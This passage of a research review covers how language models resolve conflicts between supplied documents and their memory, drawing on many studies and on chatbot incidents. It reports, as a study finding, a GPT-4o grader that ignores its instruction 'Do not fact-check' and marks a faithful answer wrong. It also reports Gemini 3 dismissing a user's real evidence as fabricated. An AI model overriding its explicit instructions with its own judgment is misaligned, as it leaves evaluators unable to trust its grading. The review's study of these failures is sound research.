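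Popularity probably reflects how well the model knows the fact. Without any document, the five models got only 40 to 62% of the questions right. A model's answer about an obscure film may have been a guess, and it makes sense to drop a guess when a source contradicts it. When the user reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence 83% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 57% if it had been right. The other models showed much smaller gaps in that condition. Jeripity Venkata used how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of unsettled facts, but it did not predict the models' choices here.

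Other studies found the same trend with different methods. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, the model kept that answer on 80% of the most popular questions. Cheng and colleagues found that each model they checked kept its remembered answers more often for popular subjects, whatever the instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues measured popularity by how often a country's name occurs in ordinary text, and found a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models.

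The effect did not appear in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may store even rare facts firmly. A simpler explanation is that the test could not reveal a difference. With the standard question format, Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital and Qwen3-32B did so only 2% of the time, whether the country was famous or obscure. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", both models preferred the remembered capital 95% of the time.

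The same problem weakens Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that popularity matters little in the first regime. The paper bases this on four models that followed the lone sentence at nearly the same rate for obscure and famous facts, but their rates were all between 94% and 100%, which would hide most differences. Llama was the one model with room to vary, and its rate fell from 95% on obscure facts to 72% on famous ones.

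### Do the regimes settle the disagreement?

Jeripity Venkata puts both early studies in the first regime and attributes their disagreement to coherence. The paper reports a 49-point gap between 47% and 96%, but the 47% is a rate of keeping memory and the 96% is a rate of following context. If models followed the document 96% of the time, they kept their memory at most 4% of the time, so the gap is about 43 points.

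Jeripity Venkata's experiments cannot test the explanation, because every question used the same kind of short, assertive sentence. The best evidence for it remains Xie and colleagues' comparison, in which the same models resisted edited passages but accepted newly written ones.

That comparison doesn't explain why T5 often repeated memorized answers in 2021. Longpre and colleagues used swapped names throughout, yet T5's memorization ratio was 29.5% on training questions and 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. The ratio was also higher when they trained T5 with less relevant passages, which presumably taught it to ignore them. When they added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, although the test passages still had swapped names. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts (2022)* reports ratios of only 2 to 15%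 when every supplied document had been altered. So a model can follow even incoherent passages if it was trained to rely on them. Coherence explains much of how ChatGPT behaved, but the contrast with the 2021 results also depends on the earlier models' training.

The second regime has a different problem because it combines two situations that call for different responses. In one, a model sees its own earlier answer in the conversation. In the other, tested by Xie and colleagues, it sees one passage supporting its remembered answer and one false passage. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 65% of the time in this balanced case and 9% of the time when both passages were false. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But if two equally good sources cancel out, a rational model should return to its prior belief, so preferring memory in a balanced case isn't necessarily a bias.

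The models' sensitivity to passage order is harder to defend. PaLM2 kept its remembered answer 39% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72% when it came last. For Llama2-7B, the figures were 33% and 83%. Reordering the same two passages adds no evidence, so it should not change the answer.

### A user and a document at once

In practice, a chatbot may receive both a user's opinion and a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. They presented right and wrong claims as coming from a user, a document or both. The wording stayed largely the same, so any difference in how the models treated users and documents should come from the source label.

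In 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, the document had more influence than the user. The preference was usually modest, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers added question-specific details to the claims. Post-training seems to strengthen the preference. The Llama base models gave users slightly more weight, while the instruction-tuned versions favored documents.

Most models accepted both right and wrong claims. On average, they accepted a right claim 78 to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, depending on the source and question set. They kept a right answer only 31 to 41% of the time when the claim was wrong.

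Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on examples that mixed right, wrong and conflicting claims. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B kept its right answers against wrong claims 67% of the time, up from 18%. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted correct claims 65% of the time, down from 92%. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model resisting all claims more, whether right or wrong.

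The sum of the two rates shows how much was real discrimination, since a model totals 100 whether it accepts every claim (0 and 100) or ignores every claim (100 and 0). Qwen3-8B's total rose from 110 to 132, and Llama-3-8B's from 111 to 124. Fine-tuning on plain questions, with no claims in them, gave totals of 119 for Qwen and 117 for Llama, so a good part of the gain may not have required practice with conflicts.

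### Obedience or credulity

Researchers may grade a reply on whether it is faithful to the passage or on whether it is true, so the same reply can be right in one study and wrong in another. Longpre and colleagues counted "Taiwan", the altered passage's answer, as correct, while Wu and colleagues would have marked it as an error.

A following rate also doesn't show why the model followed the passage. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the evidence, so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave no such instruction with the single sentence, but the prompt still resembled a reading exercise. The false answers were chosen at random, and some were absurd. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Claude gave the false answer to all but 4 of the 450 questions, so absurdity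 can rarely have stopped it from doing so. A person given that sentence and then asked who Rand Paul's father is might also answer "Shamshi-Adad I" without believing it.

Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were far less likely to follow the false sentence when told to use their own knowledge, which suggests that they had often followed it out of obedience. Clearer instructions could correct misplaced obedience but would not help a model that cannot tell the passage is false. A researcher has to ask the model about the passage itself, as well as the original question, to tell these cases apart.

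## Telling a model which source to use

An instruction can specify which source a model should use. Suppose the context includes "Paris is in England" and the question is which country Paris is in. The right answer is "England" if the instruction is to use only the context, and "France" if the instruction is to ignore the context. A researcher can ask the question twice with the same context, change only the instruction, and see whether the answer changes.

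### Pair accuracy

Minder and colleagues score this test by pair accuracy, the share of items a model answers correctly under both instructions. For N items:

pair accuracy = (1/N) × the sum of C × M over all items

C is 1 if the model gives the context's answer when told to use the context, and M is 1 if it gives the remembered answer when told to use memory. Each is otherwise 0. The two are multiplied, so an item counts only when both are 1.

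If a model always copies from the context, it answers "England" under both instructions, so C is 1, M is 0 and their product is 0. Its pair accuracy across all items is therefore zero, and so is that of a model that always answers from memory. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two instructions, would give each model 50%, even though neither ever switches sources.

Pair accuracy can't be higher than the lower of the model's accuracies under the two instructions. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction has a pair accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on how many items it gets wrong under both. A model can also score low because it never learned the answers it is told to recall.

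In results first posted in November 2024, Minder and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, mostly on paragraphs that a language model had written to support false claims. In one, a Finn named Pasi Rautiainen moves to Tunisia and receives honorary citizenship, and the model must state his citizenship. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, the models reached pair accuracies of 85 to 95%. Llama reached about 88% without fine-tuning when the prompt included ten worked examples. With neither, it scored well below the 73% it reached when the researchers set the choice directly by changing one direction in its internal activations.

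The skill transferred only partly to other material. In one set of questions, the context might say that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the model had to say which country Tunis is in. The fine-tuned Llama did slightly worse on these than on the original questions, and the version with ten examples did much worse. Both did much worse on arithmetic, where the context might redefine 5 as 9 and the question might ask for (5 + 1)/2, which is 5 according to the context and 3 from memory. The models followed the context better when it stated the final answer than when it changed one step of the working. The 85 to 95% therefore mostly measures how well the models choose between copying an answer and recalling one.

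The form of the instruction also mattered. Some prompts gave it as a number, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1", instead of a sentence. After training on the numbers, Llama could also follow sentences, but it struggled when trained on sentences and given numbers.

### Newer models and one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested the third regime by instructing five newer models without fine-tuning or worked examples. The test used 100 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence false document. In one prompt, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge, and in the other, to use their own knowledge, adding that the document might contain errors.

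All five models gave the document's false answer in 100% of the replies that counted when told to use the document, and in 6 to 71% when told to use their own knowledge. Changing this instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study.

These percentages leave out replies that matched neither the false answer nor the remembered one. Jeripity Venkata also reports rates that count every reply, for obscure, middling and famous facts. The last three columns show the totals under the "own knowledge" instruction, which we calculated from those rates, out of 100 questions.

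| Model | Published rate of false answers | False answer | Remembered answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Pair accuracy on these questions was therefore at most 77% for GPT-5.5, 45% for Gemini and 26% for DeepSeek. Some "neither" replies may be refusals or different guesses about an obscure film rather than failures to switch. But avoiding the document's answer is clearly easier than giving the remembered one.

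Gemini had kept following false sentences even when its own answer was in the conversation. The drop in how often it did so, to 6 in 100, shows that it could ignore a document and had been following documents by default. Llama and DeepSeek often repeated the document's answer even after being told not to use it.

Even when told to use their own knowledge, DeepSeek and Claude gave the false answer more often for obscure facts than for famous ones. DeepSeek gave it for 76% of obscure facts and 39% of famous ones, and Claude for 12% of obscure facts and 0% of famous ones.

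The two prompts tell the model to use different sources, and only one also warns that the document may contain errors. That warning would be a reason to trust the document less even without an instruction about which source to use, so it may account for some of the drop.

### The same fact in five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) used whole passages and a wider range of tasks. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

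The researchers began with questions that have at least two acceptable answers, each supported by a passage. To test a model's beliefs, they asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model accepted one answer every time and rejected the other. Requiring a rejection matters because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes. This filter left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B, so the results for OLMo2-7B are less certain.

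Each question then came with one of three kinds of passage:

- An agreeing passage supports the answer the model believes.
- A plausible contradiction is the existing passage for the other acceptable answer. For example, one source has the US Navy adopting the Whitehead torpedo in 1892 and another in 1894.
- An implausible contradiction is a passage that GPT-4o rewrote to be hard to believe. In the torpedo example, the navy buys the design from the French and starts using it in 1752, before the United States existed.

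The table shows the five tasks for a question about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's answer from memory is fishing, and the contradicting passage mentions IT, medicine, engineering and trading.

| Task | Instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence about IT and other fields |
| Context only | Use only the passage | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
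| Memory only | Ignore the passage and use your own belief | Fishing |
| Both sources | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Both answers |
| Two passages | Reflect an agreeing and a contradicting passage | Both answers |

All the tasks except extraction were multiple choice, with four options.

The memory-only task always included the same instruction to ignore the passage, but scores still varied with what the passage said. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7 when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8 when the contradiction was implausible. Scores for all five open models followed the same order. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 76.7, 25.7 and 48.4.

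On the context-only task, models scored lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with what they remembered. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 31 points. Sun and colleagues call this the largest gap of any model, but their full results show larger ones for Qwen2.5-14B (from 87.4 to 41.6) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 78.8 to 42.6). OLMo2-7B's score fell by less than two points.

On the extraction task, all five open models scored higher with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, so poor reading doesn't explain the losses. The models could find the relevant sentence but had more trouble answering from it.

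In Kawada and Kellis's formula, an instruction to use only the passage should reduce the weight on the model's prior to zero, and an instruction to use only memory should reduce the push from the passage to zero. In these experiments, neither instruction entirely removed the unwanted source's influence.

The agreeing passage is an imperfect baseline because it contains the right answer, so a model could score well on the memory-only task by copying it. GPT-5.2's 55-point drop therefore combines the harm from a contradicting passage with the loss of a helpful one. A test with no passage would separate the two.

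GPT-5.2's score of 33.7 looks much worse than GPT-5.5's 5 false answers in 100, but the gap may reflect differences between the tests as well as the models. Jeripity Venkata picked false answers at random, which often made them absurd, and warned the model about errors. *Task Matters* used plausible contradictions from real sources. A model that can ignore random false answers when asked may still follow plausible ones.

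The open models did badly on the last two tasks. When the contradiction was plausible, they chose both right answers and no others on at most 2.1% of the both-sources questions and 10.2% of the two-passage questions. This is hard to see in the main scores, which use F1, a measure that combines the share of chosen answers that are right with the share of right answers that were chosen. A model that chooses only one of two right answers gets an F1 of 67, so GPT-5.2 could have scored its 59.7 on the two-passage task while usually choosing only one.

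### Reasons and repetition

Sun and colleagues next tried to make the plausible passages more persuasive by adding reasons for the contradicting answer. The passage about Kodimunai now mentioned rising education levels and better links to nearby cities. To control for length, they also repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with reasons.

Reasons generally helped on the context-only task, where the model had to follow the passage, and hurt on the memory-only task, where it had to ignore the passage. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 70.2 to 85.5 on the first task and fell from 25.7 to 4.1 on the second. Mistral-7B rose from 28.5 to 42.2 on the first and fell from 18.4 to 6.4 on the second. OLMo2-7B was the exception and got slightly worse on both.

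The likely explanation is that reasons make the model's answer match the passage more often, whatever the instruction, without making the model better at choosing between sources. Matching the passage is right in only one of the two tasks.

Repetition helped on the context-only task about as much as reasons did, or more, and hurt performance less on the memory-only task. When the model still made mistakes, it tended to give the answer that appeared more often in the prompt. An application that repeats its documents may get more faithful answers, but some of the gain comes from the model giving extra weight to repeated evidence.

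### Models as judges

Researchers often use one language model to grade another. The judge receives a reference answer and a reply, and decides whether they match. This resembles the context-only task, because the judge should accept the reference answer even if it is false.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 50 free-text replies that people had also graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between the two human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human. With only 50 replies, the size of that difference is uncertain.

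One of the disagreements shows how a judge's knowledge can interfere with its grading. The question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the reply repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though its instructions included "Do not fact-check or rely on world knowledge."

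Such a judge will underestimate how often models follow false passages, because it marks down faithful answers that it classifies as false. Sun and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions for their main results. They suggest that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect, because GPT-5.2 has more firm beliefs, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

### The cost of "use only the provided facts"

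Many RAG systems include a grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied material. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) measured the instruction's effect when no material is supplied. Canedo tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions based on Wikidata. Each answer received an F1 score between 0 and 1 for its word overlap with the correct answer.

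The models scored 0.299 with a plain prompt to answer to the best of their knowledge. They scored 0.035 when told that no facts were available and that they should use only the provided facts. A second version of this strict instruction gave 0.019, so the effect didn't depend on one choice of words.

A low score here mostly means that the models followed the instruction. They had been told to use only the supplied facts and were given none, so declining to answer was correct. The result shows that an instruction can suppress memory almost completely when no passage competes with it, but it is weak evidence about working systems, which normally do supply facts.

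The instruction matters in experiments that compare answers with and without documents. Canedo first gave the strict instruction only to the models that received facts, and facts appeared to lower scores by 0.082 on three-step questions and by 0.338 on four-step questions. When both groups had the strict instruction, facts raised scores by 0.268 on the three-step questions, and the four-step result was positive but inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding because it mixed the effect of the instruction with the effect of the facts.

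Canedo couldn't measure how much the instruction hurts performance when the right facts are present, because the strict prompt also required a fixed answer format. The comparison prompt allowed free text, which the scoring program read less reliably. Depending on how the program handled free text, the strict prompt appeared either to lower the score by 0.045 or to raise it by 0.039.

*MisleadQA* (2026) gives an estimate from a different test. Its instruction told models to answer only from applicable context and to abstain if that context was missing or conflicting. With the right passage in the prompt, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. The effect was much larger when the only passage was a misleading one that didn't apply to the question:

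| Reply to an inapplicable, misleading passage | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer suggested by the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Right answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |

The instruction halved the number of wrong answers but removed nearly all the right ones, which the models must have drawn from memory. The instruction required them to abstain, so here too they were mostly following it. Even so, 15% of the time they chose the misleading answer from a passage they should have ignored. They should also have abstained when the prompt contained both the right passage and one that contradicted it, but they did so only 44% of the time.

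A grounding instruction may make sense for a legal or medical system, where an unsupported answer is worse than none. In other systems, it keeps the model from using a lot of correct knowledge whenever the search fails.

### Questions that need both sources

To answer some questions, like the earlier one about Z-man's planet, a model must combine a supplied fact with a remembered one. The supplied fact may also contradict something else the model remembers, as in this example from *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025): "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"

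To answer "Italy", a model must set aside its memory that Paris is in France but use its memory that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An instruction to ignore all memory would rule out using the second fact, which the model needs. Having to use memory selectively also makes this question harder than the one about Tunis, where the context supplied every step.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would score 50%. Each prompt supplied a causal claim that had one of four relations to what the model already knew:

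| Supplied claim | Example | Question | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
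| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; GPT-5 nearly perfect |

Only the first row of the table includes results from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 160 worked examples. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% for new claims but helped only slightly for contradictory ones. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't solve the problem either.

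Some of the errors may come from the questions. A model told that rain expands deserts could reasonably deny that rain promotes cactus growth, because too much water harms cacti. The Eiffel Tower question makes the hypothetical clearer than the rain examples do. A score near 50% on yes-or-no questions is also hard to interpret, although Yamin and colleagues report that the answers alternated between stored and supplied facts.

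Another possible explanation for commercial models' failures is that their later training, which rewards factual answers, discourages them from accepting a false premise. To rule this out, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on hypothetical questions. Each premise changed the first step needed for the answer, changed the second step, or was irrelevant. A change to the second step is harder to handle. In the Eiffel Tower question, for instance, the premise about Paris becomes relevant only after the model has recalled where the tower is. Even without training that rewards factual answers, the models had difficulty learning this kind of reasoning through fine-tuning, which often damaged the facts they had already stored.

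### Is this just poor instruction-following?

A model that often ignores instructions would fail all these tests even if it had no special difficulty with conflicting knowledge. Small models do often ignore instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives examples in which a model receives an unusual instruction for a familiar task and still produces the usual correct answer.

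Sun and colleagues tried to rule this out by varying the strength of their instructions. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one "Answer the question based only on", and the strong one "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". They tested Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B and concluded that the wording changed the scores but not the pattern across passages.

On the memory-only task, Mistral did a little better with the strong instruction than with the weak one. Its score rose from 47.9 to 55.1 with an agreeing passage, from 18.5 to 23.1 with a plausible contradiction, and from 36.5 to 47.0 with an implausible one. The plausible contradiction was still by far the most harmful passage. But the strong instruction lowered OLMo2-7B's average over all tasks from 44.5 to 30.8.

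On the context-only task, the control contradicts the main result. Mistral scored higher with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones at all three strengths. With the neutral instruction, it scored 44.8 with an agreeing passage and 57.5 with a plausible contradiction, whereas the corresponding scores in the main results were 65.3 and 28.5. The control therefore supports only the memory-only finding, and only for a small model. Sun and colleagues did not run it on GPT-5.2.

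A second check used only questions that a model had answered perfectly with an agreeing passage, and again found lower scores with contradictions. This check has a different flaw, because selecting questions with a score of 100 meant that the scores with contradictions could hardly have been higher. The order also changed on the memory-only task, where Mistral now scored higher with plausible contradictions (63.5) than with implausible ones (45.3).

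Comparisons that keep the instruction the same answer the objection better. GPT-5.2 scored 33.7 or 71.8 on the memory-only task, depending on how believable the passage was. DeepSeek repeated the false document about twice as often for obscure facts as for famous ones. A general tendency to ignore instructions would not produce these differences. The models did fail to follow instructions, but how often depended on how believable the source was and how well they knew the answer.

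## Facts that changed after training

In most of the tests so far, the passage was false and the model was right to resist it. When the world has changed since the training data ended, the passage is usually right and the model's memory is out of date. The type of fact can help a model tell the two cases apart. A rational model would start with less confidence in its memory of a baseball player's team than of his birthplace, because only the team can change. It would trust the remembered team even less if its training data were older.

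### Teams and birthplaces

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models use this clue. Its dataset, WikiRecentChanges, was built from a December 2025 copy of Wikidata. The 2,350 changed facts are entries dated 2025 for relations such as team membership and political office. The 2,381 stable facts cover relations such as birthplace and mother.

For each of these real changes, the language model Qwen-3-14B then wrote a true passage based on Wikipedia and a false one, each three or four sentences long. In one false passage, the baseball player Juan Soto joins the San Diego Padres in early 2025, though he actually played for the New York Mets.

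Some facts in the changed and stable groups don't fit their labels. Nearly a fifth of the changed facts are awards, and winning an award in 2025 doesn't make an earlier award false. The stable facts include citizenship, religion and political party, which can change. Qwen-3-14B classified 32% of the stable group as changeable.

The researchers tested eight open models, nearly all with training data that ended before 2025. Without a passage, the models answered 34 to 57% of the stable questions correctly, but only 4 to 12% of the changed ones. In the main test, the researchers instructed the models to judge whether the passage was trustworthy and not to use it just because it was there. Following instructions therefore explains less of any reliance on the passage than it does in tests where models are told to answer from it.

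The table shows results for the six reasoning models, in percentages. The "dates" prompt added the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date. The "dates and advice" prompt also told the model to consider whether the answer changes over time, and to accept or reject the passage on that basis.

| Model | Changed facts, true passage: right answers | With dates | With dates and advice | Stable facts, false passage: false answers | With dates and advice |
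|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 91.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.5 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 57.8 | 57.5 |

With the standard prompt, the models that accepted the most real updates also tended to accept the most falsehoods about stable facts. Only gpt-oss-120b followed true passages about changes more often than false passages about stable facts such as birthplaces. Models accepted passages at about the same rate whether or not they had known the answer, so ignorance of the stable facts doesn't seem to explain why they accepted the falsehoods.

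### What the advice changed

In *When Facts Change*, prompting six models to consider whether a fact could change made four of them more accurate on changed facts. gpt-oss-20b gained 20 percentage points, and it had not simply become more credulous, since it accepted only 4 points more falsehoods about stable facts. The paper's abstract reports that the prompt does not improve accuracy, but the results support this only for stable facts, where the models accepted about as many falsehoods as without the prompt.

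The dates alone produced more than half the gain in all four of these models, and nearly all of it in Phi-4-mini and Qwen-3-8B. A model may do better just because the dates indicate that a year or more has passed since its training data ended.

The models' accuracy did not depend on their writing more about change. Wallat and colleagues had Qwen-3-14B read each reasoning trace and judge whether the model had used the fact's changeability to settle the conflict. Its judgments matched a person's on 94% of a sample of 50 traces. With the full advice, the share of such traces for changed facts rose from 3% to 24% in the DeepSeek model, but its accuracy fell by 4 points. With only the dates added, the share fell from 28% to 18% in Phi-4-mini, but its accuracy rose by 5 points.

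The models almost never reasoned this way about stable facts, doing so in at most 1.3% of traces with the standard prompt. For example, they hardly ever rejected a false birthplace on the grounds that birthplaces don't change.

### Detecting the conflict and using it

The researchers also looked for the step where the reasoning failed. They took 1,000 traces of each type from a small model and a larger one and had the judge check each step separately.

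| What the trace contained | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact, false passage | gpt-oss-120b, stable fact, false passage | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact, true passage | gpt-oss-120b, changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the conflict | 16.8% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 19.6% |
| Considered whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 79.0% | 29.4% | 90.9% |
| Used this to accept or reject the passage | 3.1% | 3.5% | 25.3% | 62.9% |

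Wallat and colleagues conclude that small models mostly fail to detect the conflict, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on it. This description fits the stable facts best. In 79% of the traces for those facts, the larger model considered whether the fact could change, but it used the result in only 3.5%. With changed facts, it used the result most of the time.

The claim that larger models have largely solved detection is harder to accept, given detection rates of 42% on stable questions and 20% on changed facts. The 42% may be better than it looks, because the researchers chose the stable questions so that the model knew the answer to only half of them. By the researchers' definition, a model must notice a conflict before it can use changeability to settle it, yet the judge found such use in 63% of the larger model's traces on changed facts and found that the model noticed a conflict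 in only 20%. At least one of these measurements must be inaccurate, so the exact point of failure remains uncertain.

### Knowing the new fact and giving the old one

A model can give an outdated answer even if its training data included the newer fact. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. Phan and Nguyen (*ViAdminShift*, 2026) asked 67 models about the reform and found that at least 20 had learned about it. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of these models gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

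These models had stored both the older and the newer answer, and they gave the older one by default. A researcher who asks a plain question to find out what a model "remembers" may therefore get only the older answer.

Where the date appears seems to matter too. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Because the settings differed in both reasoning and date position, the gap may not be due to position alone, and the test covered only 80 addresses, with one run each. Still, an operator can't assume that a date in the system prompt will be enough.

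Phan and Nguyen also gave models an old and a new passage from the same source, as a search might. Small models with no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models with that knowledge. The knowledge probably helped, but the five also differed from the others in size or developer.

### Real documents and invented ones

Earlier work suggested that models readily change their answers when shown real documents. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory and supplied a real passage with the right answer (*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*). On average, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer 1.6% of the time, Mixtral-8x7B 2.2% and GPT-3.5 3.5%.

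This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that models usually follow coherent passages, but not with Longpre and colleagues' 2021 finding that models kept to the answers they remembered. However, one prompt printed in the paper told the model to extract the answer directly from the context, which may partly explain the result. Most of the questions also weren't about facts that had changed. A model that wrongly says Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, for example, may be guessing rather than recalling something that used to be true.

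Repeating the old answer accounted for only a small part of the errors. The Llama model gave a different wrong answer 21% of the time, which suggests that it often misread the passage. Newer models show a similar pattern on WikiRecentChanges. With the standard prompt, gpt-oss-20b missed nearly half the real updates, but it repeated the answer it had given without a passage only 10% of the time. A model can therefore rarely repeat its old answer and still fail to take in the new fact.

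Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer they remembered if it also appeared in the passage. For example, a model asked who headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show might answer Beyoncé, whom the passage names as a guest of the actual headliner, Coldplay. For Llama2-7B, having the remembered answer in the passage raised the failure rate by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the question set. Adding the remembered answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the failure rate on one set from 1.4% to 12.5%.

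Pages about changed facts are especially likely to contain the old answer, because they often describe the past as well as the present. Kortukov and colleagues checked this with questions whose answers change over time, and found the model's remembered answer on the source page 23 to 33% of the time. About half of those remembered answers were wrong. Tests that replace the old answer with a false one miss this problem, because the old answer is no longer on the page to compete with the new one.

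Search results are also less clear than the passages in most experiments. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a piece of evidence, mostly from web searches. About half the evidence took no clear position or was too little to settle the claim. Llama 3.1 8B's initial judgment conflicted with 58% of the passages that supported a claim, compared with 97% in a synthetic set. Evidence against a claim often made the two small models they tested more likely to judge it true in the synthetic sets, but this rarely happened with real evidence.

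The same caution applies to proposed remedies. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques for changing how models use context, across 11 models including GPT-4.1. Many performed better on simple synthetic facts than on natural text, and most had trouble handling relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages equally well.

As the synthetic tests show, a model usually follows a clear, coherent passage over its memory, but does so less often when the remembered answer also appears in the text it is shown. The failure rates in these tests are a poor guide to real searches, where the passage may be inconclusive and the old answer may appear alongside the new one.

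### Chatbots that denied the news

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, 2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. According to Karpathy's post, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model dismissed his news articles and images as fabrications and argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated. It accepted the date once it could search.

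Gemini had received correct evidence and rejected it, so this was a true context-memory conflict. Search changed the answer, perhaps because the model gave more weight to results from its own tool than to material from a user. Kawada and Kellis found such a preference in arithmetic, but one conversation isn't enough to establish it here.

The suspicion sometimes persisted with search switched on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post, describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the search results as possible "alternate reality or satire". The final answers were nearly always reasonable, but took the model a lot of effort to reach. The problem predates Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user of Google's developer forum reports that the older model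 attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock.

The other incident followed the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it hours later. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity also denied it. When asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR concludes that the error probably came from not starting a search. More coverage was available by the second test, but Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot had avoided the mistake in the first, so the news was probably already available online.

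If ChatGPT didn't search, it had only the user's question and no document to compare with its memory. It had good reason to doubt a surprising claim, but because its training data ended in September 2024, it had no basis for a flat denial. It treated having no record of an event as evidence that the event hadn't happened.

These reports show that such failures occur in working products, but not how often, because people rarely share conversations in which a chatbot gets the date right.

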